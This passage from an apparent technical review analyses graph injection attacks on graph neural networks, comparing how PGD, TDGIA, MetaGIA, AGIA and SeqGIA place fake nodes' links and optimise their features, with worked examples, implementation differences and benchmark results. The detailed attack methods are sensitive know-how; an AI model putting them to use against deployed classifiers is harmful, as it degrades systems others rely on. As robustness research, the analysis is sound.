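Random placement does not depend on how many links a target already has. For example, a paper with 30 neighbours is as likely to receive a fake citation as a paper with three, although the predicted class of the paper with 30 is much harder to change.

It also spreads the edges unevenly. GRB's full test set for Cora has 804 target papers, so Chen and colleagues' 1,200 edges average about 1.5 per target. If each fake paper cites 20 different targets at random, about 180 targets receive no fake citation, and the attack can reach them only through their neighbours.

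In the earlier worked example, 1,200 well-placed edges could flip 400 nodes that each had three honest neighbours. If all 804 targets had three honest neighbours, placing the same 1,200 edges at random would give only about 150 of them the three or more edges needed to flip them.

Spreading the edges evenly would be worse than placing them at random, which by chance gives some targets enough edges to flip them. GRB's code for TDGIA has a "uniform" option that gives each target an edge in turn. With 1,200 edges, every target would get one or two, and none of the nodes in the example would flip.

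A fake paper's random targets also usually belong to several subjects, so some of its links may help the model, as the link to B did.

GRB's code wastes a few more edges because of what looks like a bug. It creates a list to record which targets a new node already has but never updates it, so it can pick the same target twice for one node. With Chen and colleagues' budget on Cora, this would affect about 14 of the 1,200 edges.

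Random placement has some advantages. Every edge goes to a target node, and each injected node uses its full degree budget. The edges also don't depend on the surrogate model, so they can't exploit a weakness that only the surrogate has. The injected nodes' features still can, because PGD fits them to the surrogate. These features also tend to become less similar to the target nodes' features as the attack proceeds, and some defences exploit this.

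These advantages may explain why smarter placement doesn't always make an attack stronger. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Cora, PGD lowered average accuracy more than TDGIA did. That comparison doesn't isolate the choice of edges, because the two attacks also optimise features differently. The "random" option in GRB's TDGIA code would allow a cleaner test, since it replaces TDGIA's chosen edges with random ones but keeps its method for optimising features.

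## How does TDGIA choose them?

TDGIA links new nodes mainly to the target nodes with the fewest links, because a new neighbour affects those nodes most. It injects the nodes in batches and optimises each batch's features against a surrogate model before choosing links for the next batch. Like PGD, it uses gradients to optimise the features, but it uses a different loss and keeps the features in range in a different way.

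### From link weights to a score

The attacker chooses a fake paper's citations before setting its features. Zou and colleagues therefore look at how much weight a message from the fake paper would have at each target, regardless of the message's content.

Take a model with one layer, in which a target $v$ receives a weighted sum of its neighbours' features $x_u$. Injection changes that sum by

$$\Delta f_v = \sum_{u\,\in\,\text{old neighbours}} \Delta w_u\, x_u \;+ \sum_{u\,\in\,\text{new neighbours}} w_u\, x_u,$$

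where $w_u$ is the weight of neighbour $u$ and $\Delta w_u$ is the change in an old neighbour's weight. The attacker can't alter the old features and hasn't chosen the new ones, so at this stage only the weights are open to influence.

The weight of a new node with $d$ links is $1/\sqrt{\deg(v)\,d}$ in a GCN and $1/\deg(v)$ in a plain average. A black-box attacker doesn't know which of these the defender uses, so TDGIA's vulnerability score mixes the two:

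$$\lambda_v = \frac{k_1}{\sqrt{\deg(v)\,d}} + \frac{k_2}{\deg(v)}, \qquad k_1 = 0.9,\quad k_2 = 0.1.$$

Here $\deg(v)$ is the number of links that the target has. Both terms shrink as it grows, so ranking targets by $\lambda_v$ alone is the same as ranking them from fewest links to most, whatever positive values $k_1$ and $k_2$ take. The constants matter only because the full score has a second factor:

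$$\mu_v = (\alpha\, p_v + 1 - \alpha)\,\lambda_v, \qquad \alpha = 0.33.$$

The attacker runs the surrogate on the current graph. Here, $p_v$ is the probability the surrogate gives to the label it predicted for $v$ before the attack. Once an earlier batch has changed a target's predicted label, $p_v$ is low, so the target drops down the ranking.

### Ranking three papers

Suppose each fake paper may have 100 links, and three genuine papers have 1, 4 and 25 links.

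| Links | GCN term | Averaging term | $\lambda$ | Full score if $p=0$ | Full score if $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.190 | 0.127 | 0.190 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.070 | 0.047 | 0.070 |
| 25 | 0.018 | 0.004 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.022 |

The confidence factor ranges only from 0.67 to 1, while $\lambda$ differs almost ninefold between the top and bottom rows, so the paper with one link comes first even if the surrogate already mislabels it with certainty. Confidence can only reorder papers with similar numbers of links. For example, a paper with 4 links can rank below one with 7, but never below one with 8.

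This prevents only some of the waste. Suppose one fake citation flips a paper that had a single link and pushes $p$ to nearly zero. The paper now has two links, so its score is about $0.114 \times 0.67 = 0.076$. A correctly labelled paper with three links can score up to 0.085, which would put it ahead. But a correctly labelled paper with four links scores at most 0.070, so the attacker will send a second fake citation to the flipped paper first.

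The score also rises with the surrogate's confidence in the correct label, which is odd. If two papers have equally many links, one that the surrogate labels correctly with 55% probability is probably easier to flip than one at 99%, but TDGIA ranks the 55% paper lower. ATDGIA, a variant by Chen and colleagues, uses $1-p$ instead of $p$.

### The smooth loss

With the links in place, TDGIA optimises the new nodes' features by minimising

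$$L_v = \max(r + \ln p_v,\, 0)^2, \qquad r = 4,$$

averaged over all targets. An ordinary attack would minimise $\ln p_v$ itself. The two losses differ most for targets that the surrogate already gets badly wrong. The smooth loss is exactly zero once $p_v$ falls below $e^{-4}$, or about 0.018, and from then on the target has no influence on the features.

The losses differ in how strongly they push down the surrogate's pre-softmax score for the right class. The push is $1-p$ for the ordinary loss and $2(4+\ln p)(1-p)$ for the smooth loss. Only the proportions within a column matter.

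| Probability of the right label | Push, ordinary loss | Push, smooth loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.31 |
| 0.27 | 0.73 | 3.93 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 3.06 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 |

The ordinary loss gives a badly misclassified paper, whose correct class has a predicted probability of 0.01, about twice as much weight as an undecided one at 0.50. The smooth loss gives the first paper no weight and concentrates on the undecided ones, with the most weight at about 0.27.

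Zou and colleagues justify the smooth loss differently. They say that gradients can explode without it, because the derivative of $\ln p$ is $1/p$, which goes to infinity as $p$ goes to zero. But the features affect $p$ only through the softmax, whose own derivative is $p(1-p)$. The product of the two derivatives is $1-p$, which never exceeds 1, so the $1/p$ term should not make the feature gradients explode if the software computes the logarithm in a numerically stable way. The loss more likely helps because it makes better use of the attack's effort.

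TDGIA's loss keeps pushing $p$ down after a label flips. With two classes, the label flips at $p = 0.5$, but the push continues until $p = 0.018$. Some of this may be useful, because a paper that only just flips on the surrogate may not flip on the defender's model.

### Keeping features in range with a sine

If an attacker clips features inside the computation that they differentiate, a feature that goes past its limit has zero gradient and gets stuck there. PGD avoids the problem by clipping after each step, so that the next gradient starts from the limit itself. TDGIA replaces the clip with a smooth curve. For each feature it optimises an unrestricted number $z$ and sets the feature to

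$$x = \frac{h+\ell}{2} + \frac{h-\ell}{2}\,\sin z,$$

where $\ell$ and $h$ are the ends of the feature range. The sine can't leave the range, and if $z$ goes too far the feature simply turns back. With a range of −1 to 1, for example, $z = 1.2$ gives 0.93, $z = 1.6$ gives almost exactly 1, and $z = 2$ gives 0.91.

This makes large steps safe. Zou and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each variable to its recent gradients. They set the learning rate to 1, so the first step moves each $z$ by about 1 and can take a feature from zero to 0.84. The PGD runs described earlier moved each feature by 0.01 per step.

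### The algorithm

The whole attack runs as follows:

1. Train a surrogate on the clean graph and record the label that it predicts for each target.
2. Run the surrogate on the current graph, and compute the full score $\mu_v$ for every target.
3. Create new nodes equal to 20% of the node budget. If there are $n$ of them with $d$ links each, link them to the $n \times d$ targets with the highest scores, one link per target.
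4. Give the new nodes random features and optimise these for 2,000 steps with the smooth loss.
5. Return to step 2 until the node budget runs out.

With a budget of 500 fake papers and 88 links each, every batch has 100 fake papers and links to 8,800 targets. Injecting nodes in sequence comes from AFGSM, which adds them one at a time, but adding them singly was too slow for hundreds of nodes on a large graph.

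Each batch adds at most one edge to a target, so five batches can add at most five. In the earlier worked example, a node with 30 original neighbours needed 21 injected edges. With five batches, TDGIA could not flip the node's classification, however many nodes it injected. The attack is designed to harm many weakly connected nodes instead of well-connected ones.

The rule works poorly if all targets are alike. Each new link lowers a target's score by raising its degree, and usually by lowering $p$ as well, so the next batch goes to targets without a fake link. In the earlier example, with 1,200 edges and 804 targets that each have three honest neighbours, TDGIA would typically give each target one or two edges, but flipping a target takes three. Random placement would flip about 150 targets. TDGIA's advantage depends on the graph having many targets with very few links, as citation graphs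 usually do.

Working in batches also takes longer. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, TDGIA took 4,079 seconds on Aminer and 6,892 on Reddit, roughly four and six times as long as PGD, respectively. A slowdown of about this size is expected, because their code runs the full number of optimisation steps for each of the five batches. Zou and colleagues say that the attack usually takes less time than training the surrogate. But their settings use five batches of 2,000 steps, and the total of 10,000 equals the number of training rounds they used for each model.

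### How GRB's version differs

Many later results for TDGIA come from the implementation in GRB, which departs from the published method in several ways:

- It swaps the two weights, with 0.9 on $1/\deg(v)$ and 0.1 on the GCN term.
- It adds one to every degree. This also avoids a division by zero for papers with no links.
- It deals out the chosen targets so that each new node gets about the same mix of predicted classes. The published algorithm has no such rule.
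- Its sine map uses only the upper feature limit, so features range from $-h$ to $h$.
- It freezes the features of earlier batches. The code does pass them to the optimiser, so the programmers may have meant to keep adjusting them.

Swapping the weights changes little. The three papers in the example would get $\lambda$ values of 0.457, 0.184 and 0.037, so the value for the paper with one link would be about 12 times that for the paper with 25 links, instead of 9 times. The order by degree stays the same. Confidence matters slightly less, so a four-link paper can fall behind a paper with at most 6 links, instead of 7.

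Mixing the classes may do more harm. A fake paper with targets from every subject will often run into the same conflict as in the PGD example, where the same features weakened one target's correct label and strengthened the other's. It can still pull two subjects towards a third, so it is unclear how much harm mixing does.

The sine map can produce values outside the allowed feature range when that range isn't symmetric around zero. Cora's range is symmetric, so this doesn't happen there. In the benchmark's version of Flickr, a graph of online images, features may range from −0.47 to 0.99, but the sine map can produce values down to −0.99, and the attack code doesn't clip them afterwards.

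The other details match the published method. The loss has $r = 4$, and each batch is 20% of the budget. The confidence factor $p+2$ is three times the published one with $\alpha = 1/3$, which leaves the ranking unchanged. But Zheng and colleagues ran TDGIA with a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 1. Chen and colleagues took their TDGIA from this code, so their results are also for the version with swapped weights.

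The code has a "clip" option that replaces the sine. This option also replaces the smooth loss with the ordinary one, so a user must edit the code to test the two features separately.

### Results at a fixed budget

Zou and colleagues tested TDGIA on three graphs with a budget of 500 new nodes with 100 links each. On the KDD-CUP graph, they used 88 links per node to avoid the contest's filters. They applied the same limits to the other attacks that they ran themselves.

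On the KDD-CUP graph, the defenders were the contest's twelve best entries. Zou and colleagues trained seven GNNs of different types as defenders on the other two graphs: ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph of 169,343 papers, and a Reddit graph of 232,965 posts. The main measure was a weighted average of the defenders' accuracies, with the most weight on the most robust defender. In the contest's weighting, for example, the most robust defender counts for 24% and the least robust for 1%.

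| Graph | No attack | TDGIA | AFGSM | FGSM with random links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD-CUP | 68.57% | 60.49% | 64.74% | 65.04% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 71.34% | 58.53% | 66.96% | 68.62% |
| Reddit | 95.62% | 88.14% | 93.61% | 93.80% |

TDGIA reduced accuracy at least twice as much as any other attack in the comparison on all three graphs. On the KDD-CUP graph, it reduced accuracy by 8.08 points, while the strongest contest entry reduced it by 3.70 points, to 64.87%.

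That comparison favours TDGIA because its limit of 88 links came from knowing, in hindsight, how the contest's defences worked. The comparison with FGSM is fairer because FGSM had the same limit and the same surrogate. FGSM lowered accuracy by 3.53 points, nearly as much as the best contest entry, so most of TDGIA's lead must come from its method.

The budgets were small relative to the damage. On Reddit, 50,000 injected edges equal only 0.4% of the existing links. That is less than one edge per target, while the average post has about 100 links. Given its score, TDGIA should attach those edges to the minority of posts with few links.

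### A later test, split by degree

Zheng and colleagues tested TDGIA again on the KDD-CUP citation graph and found a much smaller effect. They injected 1,500 nodes, three times the original node budget, with up to 100 links each, and weighted accuracy fell from 68.11% to 65.74%.

Several conditions were harder for the attacker. It had about 198,000 targets instead of 50,000, and slightly fewer edges per target as a result. Three of the ten defending models had used adversarial training, meaning they were trained on graphs that already contained injected nodes. The measure was also different, with the most robust model counting for almost two thirds of the weighted result. That model lost only 0.24 points, while the plain average over the ten fell by 5.8 points, from 66.65% to 60.81%.

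The same experiment gives the most direct evidence for targeting nodes with few links. Zheng and colleagues drew three equally sized groups of targets from the low, middle and high parts of the degree ranking and attacked each group with 500 nodes.

| Average links per target | Average accuracy, no attack | Under TDGIA | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 59.12% | 52.44% | 6.7 |
| 5.1 | 67.15% | 65.28% | 1.9 |
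| 13.3 | 73.67% | 73.17% | 0.5 |

Each group had the same edge budget per target. Papers with few links are also harder to classify without an attack, which may explain part of the difference, but a thirteenfold gap in damage fits the score's main assumption.

On Cora, Zheng and colleagues found that TDGIA was weaker than SPEIT, the attack of the team that won KDD-CUP 2020. Average accuracy across the ten most robust models was about 72.4% under SPEIT and 75.4% under TDGIA. TDGIA had been the stronger attack on the contest's own graph, where Zou and colleagues measured a drop of only 2.44 points for SPEIT.

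### Which parts of the method matter

Zou and colleagues tested TDGIA's edge selection on the KDD-CUP graph by keeping its feature optimisation and changing only how it placed edges. One alternative placed them at random, and another gave every target the same number, the most common approach in the contest. TDGIA's own selection method nearly doubled the drop in weighted accuracy.

The smooth loss contributed less. Adding it increased the drop from 3.53 to 4.14 points for FGSM and from 3.83 to 4.09 for AFGSM. FGSM with the smooth loss is close to TDGIA with random links, and its drop is about half of TDGIA's 8.08 points, which fits the result for edge choice.

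With the features optimised in the same way, choosing targets by degree clearly beat choosing them at random in these tests. This answers the question left open by the comparison of PGD and TDGIA on Cora, but only for the KDD-CUP graph. Careful placement should matter less on Cora, because Chen and colleagues had more edges per target there, about 1.5 compared with 0.88 in the KDD-CUP test.

### The effect of the surrogate

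Zou and colleagues repeated the KDD-CUP attack with seven different surrogates, always against the same twelve defences.

| Surrogate | How it treats neighbours | Drop in weighted accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | Weights each link by both nodes' degrees | 8.08 |
| APPNP | Transforms features first, then passes messages ten times | 6.81 |
| GIN | Weights a node's own features separately | 6.42 |
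| RobustGCN | Gives each node a mean and a variance to absorb noise | 6.04 |
| SGCN | Passes messages without nonlinear functions between steps | 5.69 |
| TAGCN | Combines neighbours at several distances in one layer | 5.67 |
| GraphSAGE | Combines direct neighbours according to the size of their features | 4.87 |

Even the worst surrogate, GraphSAGE, produced a stronger attack than any contest entry. Architecture still mattered, since the GCN's attack did about two thirds more damage than GraphSAGE's. The choice of links depends mainly on degree, so all seven surrogates would have chosen mostly the same targets, and the gap between their attacks probably comes from the features.

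Zou and colleagues suggest that the GCN works best as a surrogate because most other GNNs are based on it and so share its weaknesses. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also gave only one result per surrogate, with no measure of chance variation, and the difference between SGCN and TAGCN, at least, is too small to be meaningful.

The GCN in this experiment also used layer normalisation, which rescales each node's vector to a standard mean and spread and makes the model harder to attack. Zheng and colleagues cite the result as a reason to use a "raw GCN" as the surrogate, but the experiment didn't compare a raw GCN with a layer-normalised one.

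On ogbn-arxiv and Reddit, Zou and colleagues trained each type of GNN twice with different random seeds, then used one copy to build attacks and the other as a defender. One of the seven defenders was therefore a GCN with the same design and training data as the surrogate, which gave the attacker some advantage. The attacker didn't have this advantage on KDD-CUP, because contest teams had built the defences.

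### What the score leaves out

The score counts a target's own links but nothing further away. Two papers with three links each get the same $\lambda$, even if one has neighbours that an attacker could easily disturb and the other doesn't. In a model with several layers, fake papers could affect the first through those neighbours. Zou and colleagues name this as the next thing to improve.

*TDGIA: Effective Injection Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* argues that the score also suits models with more layers, by showing that the change in a target's final vector depends only on changes in link weights. But the argument assumes that these changes are much smaller than 1. In a model that averages over neighbours, a single fake citation gets half the weight if the paper has only one real link. The approximation is therefore worst for papers with few links, which TDGIA attacks first, so the case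 for the score depends on the experiments.

TDGIA also fixes each batch's links before it optimises the features. Chen and colleagues point out that attacks working in this order assume the later feature optimisation will make the best use of any links. A target with few links can be a poor choice if its own features strongly support the right label, or if misleading the fake paper's other targets requires opposite features. The value of $p$ carries a little of this information from one batch to the next, but it can't change existing links.

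## How does MetaGIA choose them?

MetaGIA scores every possible link between a new node and a target by estimating how much the link would help the attack once the new nodes' features have adapted to it. It adds the links with the best scores, optimises the features again and repeats. Chen and colleagues based it on Metattack, an earlier attack designed for a different problem.

### What MetaGIA takes from Metattack

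*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced Metattack, which poisons a graph by adding and deleting links between existing nodes. The defender will train a model on the altered graph, so a link matters mostly through its effect on training. Metattack therefore trains a surrogate model for 100 steps on the current graph, then works backwards through those steps to calculate how a small change in each link would have changed the final error. The result is a meta-gradient, a gradient taken through the steps of an inner optimisation.

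MetaGIA attacks at test time, so the surrogate's weights stay fixed and the inner optimisation adjusts the features of the injected nodes instead.

| | Metattack | MetaGIA |
|---|---|---|
| Type of attack | Poisoning by modification | Evasion by injection |
| Inner optimisation adjusts | The surrogate's weights | The new nodes' features |
| Outer step changes | Links between old nodes | Links from new nodes to targets |

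Zügner and Günnemann measured how much this difference matters by using Metattack to change 25% of the links in Cora-ML, a citation graph of 2,810 papers. A model trained on the clean graph was 85% accurate on that graph and 83% accurate on the altered one. A model trained on the altered graph was only 52% accurate, even on the clean graph. Nearly all the damage came from training, so making the same changes only at test time would have had very little effect.

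*Surrogate as Teacher* (Peng and Xu, 2026) describes meta-gradients as the dominant approach to poisoning for attackers who want to lower a model's overall accuracy but know only part of its design.

### The two-level problem

As before, $B$ holds the links between old and new nodes, $X_I$ holds the new nodes' features, and $f$ is the surrogate. Let $L(B, X_I)$ be the attack loss, for example the negative of the surrogate's error on the targets, so that a lower value means more damage. The attacker wants to solve

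$$\min_{B}\ L\big(B,\,X_I^*(B)\big), \qquad X_I^*(B) = \arg\min_{X_I} L(B, X_I),$$

with $B$ inside the node and degree budgets and $X_I$ inside the feature range. The inner problem finds the best features for a given set of links. The outer problem compares sets of links, each with the features that suit it best.

Chen and colleagues' main text puts the features in the outer problem and the links in the inner one, but their derivation of the meta-gradient puts the features inside, as here. The order doesn't affect which attack is best, because both levels minimise the same loss, but it determines which gradient the attacker has to compute.

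### The meta-gradient, term by term

The inner loop takes $S$ gradient steps of size $\alpha$:

$$X_I^{(t+1)} = X_I^{(t)} - \alpha\,\nabla_{X_I} L\big(B, X_I^{(t)}\big).$$

Each step depends on $B$, so the final features do too. The chain rule then gives the effect of the links on the final loss:

$$\nabla_B^{\text{meta}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\cdot\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial B} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial X_I}\cdot\frac{dX_I^{(S)}}{dB}\right].$$

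- $\partial L/\partial f$ is the change in the attack loss when the surrogate's outputs change.
- $\partial f/\partial B$ is the direct effect of a link, with the features held still.
- $\partial f/\partial X_I$ is the effect of the features on the outputs.
- $dX_I^{(S)}/dB$ is the change that a link would have made to the features at the end of the inner loop.

The product of the second and third factors inside the brackets is the indirect effect of a link through the features. Chen and colleagues write the very first factor as a gradient with respect to the features. This looks like a mistake, because the chain rule requires a gradient with respect to the surrogate's output, as in Metattack's version.

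The last term builds up step by step. It starts at zero, because the starting features don't depend on the links, and then follows

$$\frac{dX_I^{(t+1)}}{dB} = \frac{dX_I^{(t)}}{dB} - \alpha\left[\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial B\,\partial X_I} + \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial X_I^2}\cdot\frac{dX_I^{(t)}}{dB}\right].$$

A link changes the gradient that updates the features, and it also changes the feature values at which the attacker computes the next gradient. Computing the link's effect exactly requires taking second derivatives and storing the features at every step.

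The direct effect tends to favour targets with few links, as TDGIA's score does, but it also reflects the message's content and any effect that reaches a target through its neighbours. But MetaGIA fits both links and features to the surrogate, so the links can exploit weaknesses that the defender's model doesn't have.

### An example with two inner steps

Suppose a fake paper has a single feature $x$ between −1 and 1 and already cites one target. The attacker can add one more citation, to paper P or paper Q. Let $a_P$ and $a_Q$ be 1 if the link exists and 0 if it doesn't, and let the damage (the negative of the attack loss) be

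$$D = x + a_P\,(0.5 + 0.5x) + a_Q\,(0.1 + 1.4x).$$

The numbers are made up. The first $x$ is the harm to the paper that the fake paper already cites. A link to P does 0.5 harm whatever the fake paper contains, because it reduces the weight of P's genuine neighbours. This effect does little harm to Q, but Q is very sensitive to the feature.

The attacker starts at $x = 0$ without a second link and takes two steps of size 0.2. The slope of $D$ in $x$ is $1 + 0.5a_P + 1.4a_Q$, which is 1 while $a_P$ and $a_Q$ are both 0, so $x$ moves to 0.2 and then 0.4. At $x = 0.4$, the direct effect is 0.70 for P and 0.66 for Q, which slightly favours P.

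But a link to Q would have made the slope steeper by 1.4 and moved $x$ 0.28 further in each step, compared with only 0.10 for a link to P. Each unit of $x$ adds 1 to the damage at the paper that the fake one already cites, so the extra movement adds an equal amount of damage there.

| Candidate | Direct effect | Extra movement after step 1 | Extra movement after step 2 | Meta-gradient | Gain from a whole link |
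|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Q | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 1.22 | 2.00 |

The meta-gradient correctly picks Q. With the link to Q in place, two inner steps bring $x$ to 0.96 and the damage rises from 0.40 to 2.40. The meta-gradient underestimates this gain because it measures the effect of strengthening a link slightly, whereas a real link is either there or not.

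### The first-order approximation

Exact meta-gradients are expensive, so Chen and colleagues use an approximation modelled on MAML, a method for training models that adapt quickly to new tasks. The usual first-order version treats the final features as constants. This removes the indirect effect and leaves

$$\nabla_B^{\text{meta}} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial B}\quad\text{at } X_I = X_I^{(S)}.$$

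The attacker now optimises the features first and then chooses the link that would help most with those features. In the example, the attacker would pick P.

The approximation improves as the inner loop runs longer. In the example, $x$ reaches its limit of 1 after five steps whichever link the attacker adds, so the indirect effect is zero. The direct effects are 1.0 for P and 1.5 for Q, so the approximation also picks Q.

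More generally, the first-order gradient equals the exact one when the inner loop has found the best features. Each feature is then either at a limit or has a gradient of zero, so small adjustments bring no further gain. Chen and colleagues allow up to 500 feature steps, so their inner loop may often come close to this optimum.

This argument holds only if both levels minimise the same loss. In Metattack's strongest version they don't, because the surrogate trains on labelled papers while the attacker measures the error on unlabelled ones. Zügner and Günnemann found that the first-order approximation removed almost all of the attack's effect. With 5% of the links in Cora-ML changed, a GCN's error rate rose from 16.6% to 24.5% with the full meta-gradient, but only to 17.2% with the approximation. A compromise that sums the first-order gradients from every training step raised it to roughly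 21% to 22%.

The losses also differ if the attacker adds HAO, because Chen and colleagues apply its similarity term when optimising features but not when choosing links.

The derivation also assumes plain gradient steps, but PGD usually uses only the gradient's sign. A tiny change in a link almost never flips a sign, so the final features stay the same. Even an exact calculation would therefore give an indirect effect of zero.

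### From scores to edges

Metattack uses the gradient only to rank possible changes, because a normal gradient step would give every new node a fraction of a link to every target. It makes the single highest-ranked change that respects all limits, then retrains the surrogate and recomputes the ranking.

MetaGIA applies the same procedure to pairs of new nodes and targets. The attacker takes the pairs with the most negative gradients, since those links should lower the attack loss most, and skips any new node that has used up its degree budget. Suppose each fake paper may have one link, and the scores are 0.9 and 0.8 for the first fake paper's two candidates and 0.5 and 0.3 for the second's. The attacker takes the 0.9 link, skips the 0.8 link because the first paper already has its one link, and takes the 0.5 link.

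Updating one link at a time would take 1,200 rounds on Cora, where the attack injects 60 fake papers with 20 links each. Chen and colleagues instead update as many links per round as the degree budget allows one node. They limit the number of rounds to one sixth of the number of injected nodes, which worked best on Cora and reduces the attack there to 10 rounds.

In this setting, if each of the 10 rounds adds 20 links, the meta-gradient chooses 200 of the 1,200 links. The paper doesn't explain how the attack places the rest, so some of MetaGIA's measured effect could come from links it didn't choose by gradient. The code page, LFhase's *GIA-HAO*, says the researchers didn't tune their injection strategies exhaustively, so other settings might work better.

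Batches also make the scores less accurate. The attacker scores all links in a batch against the same graph, so it can add several links to one target when one would have been enough.

The ordinary log loss can also waste links, because it gives the most weight to targets that are already badly misclassified. Peng and Xu explain that this inflates the scores of links near those targets. They describe an earlier attack, GraD, that avoids this by using the probability itself instead of its logarithm. A node with a 1% probability for the right label then gets about one twenty-fifth of the weight of a node at 50%.

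Chen and colleagues use the log loss, cut off only when the probability of the correct label falls below one in 100 million. TDGIA's smooth loss cuts off at about 1.8%. MetaGIA can therefore keep choosing links for targets whose predicted labels have already flipped.

### What the search costs

The table gives the computational complexities that Chen and colleagues list, up to a constant factor. There are $b$ injected nodes with $d$ links each, $n$ targets, $F$ features per node and $S$ feature steps, and $N_T$ is the number of nodes close enough to a target to affect its prediction.

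| Attack | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | $bd + SF(b+N_T)$ | $bd + SF(b+N_T)$ |
| TDGIA | $n\log n + bd + SF(b+N_T)$ | $bd + SF(b+N_T)$ |
| MetaGIA | $bd\,\big[bn\log(bn) + SF(b+N_T)\big]$ | $bn + SF(b+N_T)$ |

MetaGIA is slow because the attacker repeats the whole feature optimisation for every link, which adds the extra factor $bd$. On Cora, optimising the features therefore takes 1,200 times as much computation, or 10 times as much in the batched version.

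Memory use grows much less. The $bn$ term counts the candidate links, which number only 48,240 on Cora (60 new nodes times 804 targets). Metattack has to consider every pair of old nodes, about 3.6 million in the same graph. Zügner and Günnemann say Metattack can handle at most roughly 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card.

Large graphs are still difficult for MetaGIA. Chen and colleagues attacked the citation graph ogbn-arxiv by adding 1,500 nodes with up to 100 links each. They targeted the official test set, which has 48,603 papers according to *TAGLAS* (2024), a collection of graph datasets. The attack therefore had to choose at most 150,000 links from about 73 million candidates.

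The scores alone would take up only about 290 megabytes at four bytes each. But choosing the links one at a time, with up to 500 feature steps for each, could take 75 million steps in total. The batched version would still optimise the features 250 times, compared with once for PGD.

An implementation that stores a full table of all pairs of nodes would also run out of memory. For ogbn-arxiv, the table would have nearly 29 billion entries and take up about 115 gigabytes. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) tested seven modification attacks and also found that many existing attacks don't scale well to large graphs.

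### AGIA: optimising edge weights directly

Chen and colleagues proposed a second gradient-based attack, AGIA (adaptive graph injection attack), which avoids both the meta-gradient and the link-by-link search. It treats each possible link as a weight between 0 and 1 and alternates between features and weights:

1. Give the new nodes random features and optimise these for the current links.
2. Hold the features still and take gradient steps on all the link weights, clipping them to the range from 0 to 1.
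3. For each new node, keep the $d$ largest weights as links and drop the rest.
4. Return to step 1 for a fixed number of rounds.

A penalty in step 2 pushes each new node's weights towards a sum of $d$, so that step 3 has less to cut. Suppose a fake paper is allowed two links ($d = 2$) and its weights are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. They add up to 2.4, so the penalty is proportional to the excess of 0.4. Step 3 then keeps the first two links and drops the others, even though the 0.6 link influenced the optimisation nearly as much as the 0.7 link.

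The attacker sets the number of rounds, so it doesn't grow with the number of links. With $R$ rounds and $E$ weight steps per round, the time is

$$R\,\big[E\,bn + (E+S)\,F\,(b+N_T)\big].$$

Chen and colleagues used Adam for the weight steps because it worked better than PGD. Their printed algorithm ends with step 3, so the final features fit the previous round's links unless the attacker optimises them again.

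Another attack on graph structure, *Everything Perturbed All at Once* (2023), also lets links take continuous values. It simulates the surrogate's training with a single step, which avoids accumulating a meta-gradient over many steps.

### SeqGIA: one batch of targets at a time

AGIA still has to handle every pair of new nodes and targets at once. For larger graphs, Chen and colleagues ran both AGIA and MetaGIA inside SeqGIA, which divides the problem into batches. In each batch, the attacker does the following:

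1. Rank the targets by the vulnerability score of ATDGIA, the TDGIA variant, and select those at the top.
2. Create a share of the new nodes, by default 20% of the node budget.
3. Choose links and features for these nodes with AGIA or MetaGIA, using only the selected targets.
4. Add the finished nodes to the graph and start the next batch.

ATDGIA's score is higher for targets with few links and low confidence in the predicted label. It is zero for any target whose label has already flipped, so SeqGIA can attack other targets instead.

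By default, a batch has as many targets as links to place, or all the targets if there are fewer targets than links. On ogbn-arxiv, a batch has 300 new nodes and 30,000 targets, which gives 9 million candidate links instead of 73 million. The ranking leaves out 38% of the targets before MetaGIA uses the gradient, so its results on this graph partly reflect a degree-based rule much like TDGIA's.

The ranking has no such influence in Chen and colleagues' tests with only 800 targets. Each batch has more than 800 links to place, so it includes every target, and SeqGIA splits up only the new nodes.

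### The three attacks side by side

The last row counts how often each attack optimises features on Cora, which accounts for most of the running time.

| | PGD | TDGIA | MetaGIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it chooses edges | Picks targets at random | Picks mainly the targets with the fewest links | Picks the pairs of new nodes and targets with the best gradients |
| How it chooses features | Gradient-sign steps with clipping | Adam with a smooth loss and a sine map | PGD steps, repeated after each update of the edges |
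| Do the features influence the edges? | No | Slightly, because earlier batches change the surrogate's confidence | Yes, because the gradients depend on the current features |
| Feature optimisations on Cora | 1 | 5, one per batch | 1,200 with single edges, 10 with batches |

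## Which of the three lowers accuracy most at the same budget?

None of the three is consistently the strongest. Chen and colleagues compared them in eight tests on six graphs. Average accuracy was 51.7% under MetaGIA, 52.4% under PGD and 52.5% under TDGIA. PGD places its edges at random, so choosing edges carefully brought little benefit on average, although it made a large difference in some tests.

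### How the comparison worked

Every attack used a three-layer GCN as its surrogate. Chen and colleagues then ran 38 other models on each attacked graph and took the unweighted average of their accuracies. Most of these models have some protection, such as layer normalisation or adversarial training, and 12 ignore or down-weight edges between dissimilar nodes. Only three have no defence: the plain versions of GCN, GraphSAGE and the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

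In four of the tests, the attacker tried to mislead the models on every test node. In the other four, the attacker had only 800 targets: the 200 that the surrogate classified by the widest margin, the 200 with the narrowest margin, and 400 random ones. Within each test, all attacks had the same node and degree budgets, but computing time was not limited.

| Targets | Graph | Injected nodes | Links per node | Added nodes | Added edges | Injected links per target |
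|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test nodes | Cora | 60 | 20 | 2.24% | 23.31% | 1.5 |
| All test nodes | Citeseer | 90 | 10 | 2.82% | 21.57% | 0.9 |
| All test nodes | Computers | 300 | 150 | 2.18% | 18.30% | 10.9 |
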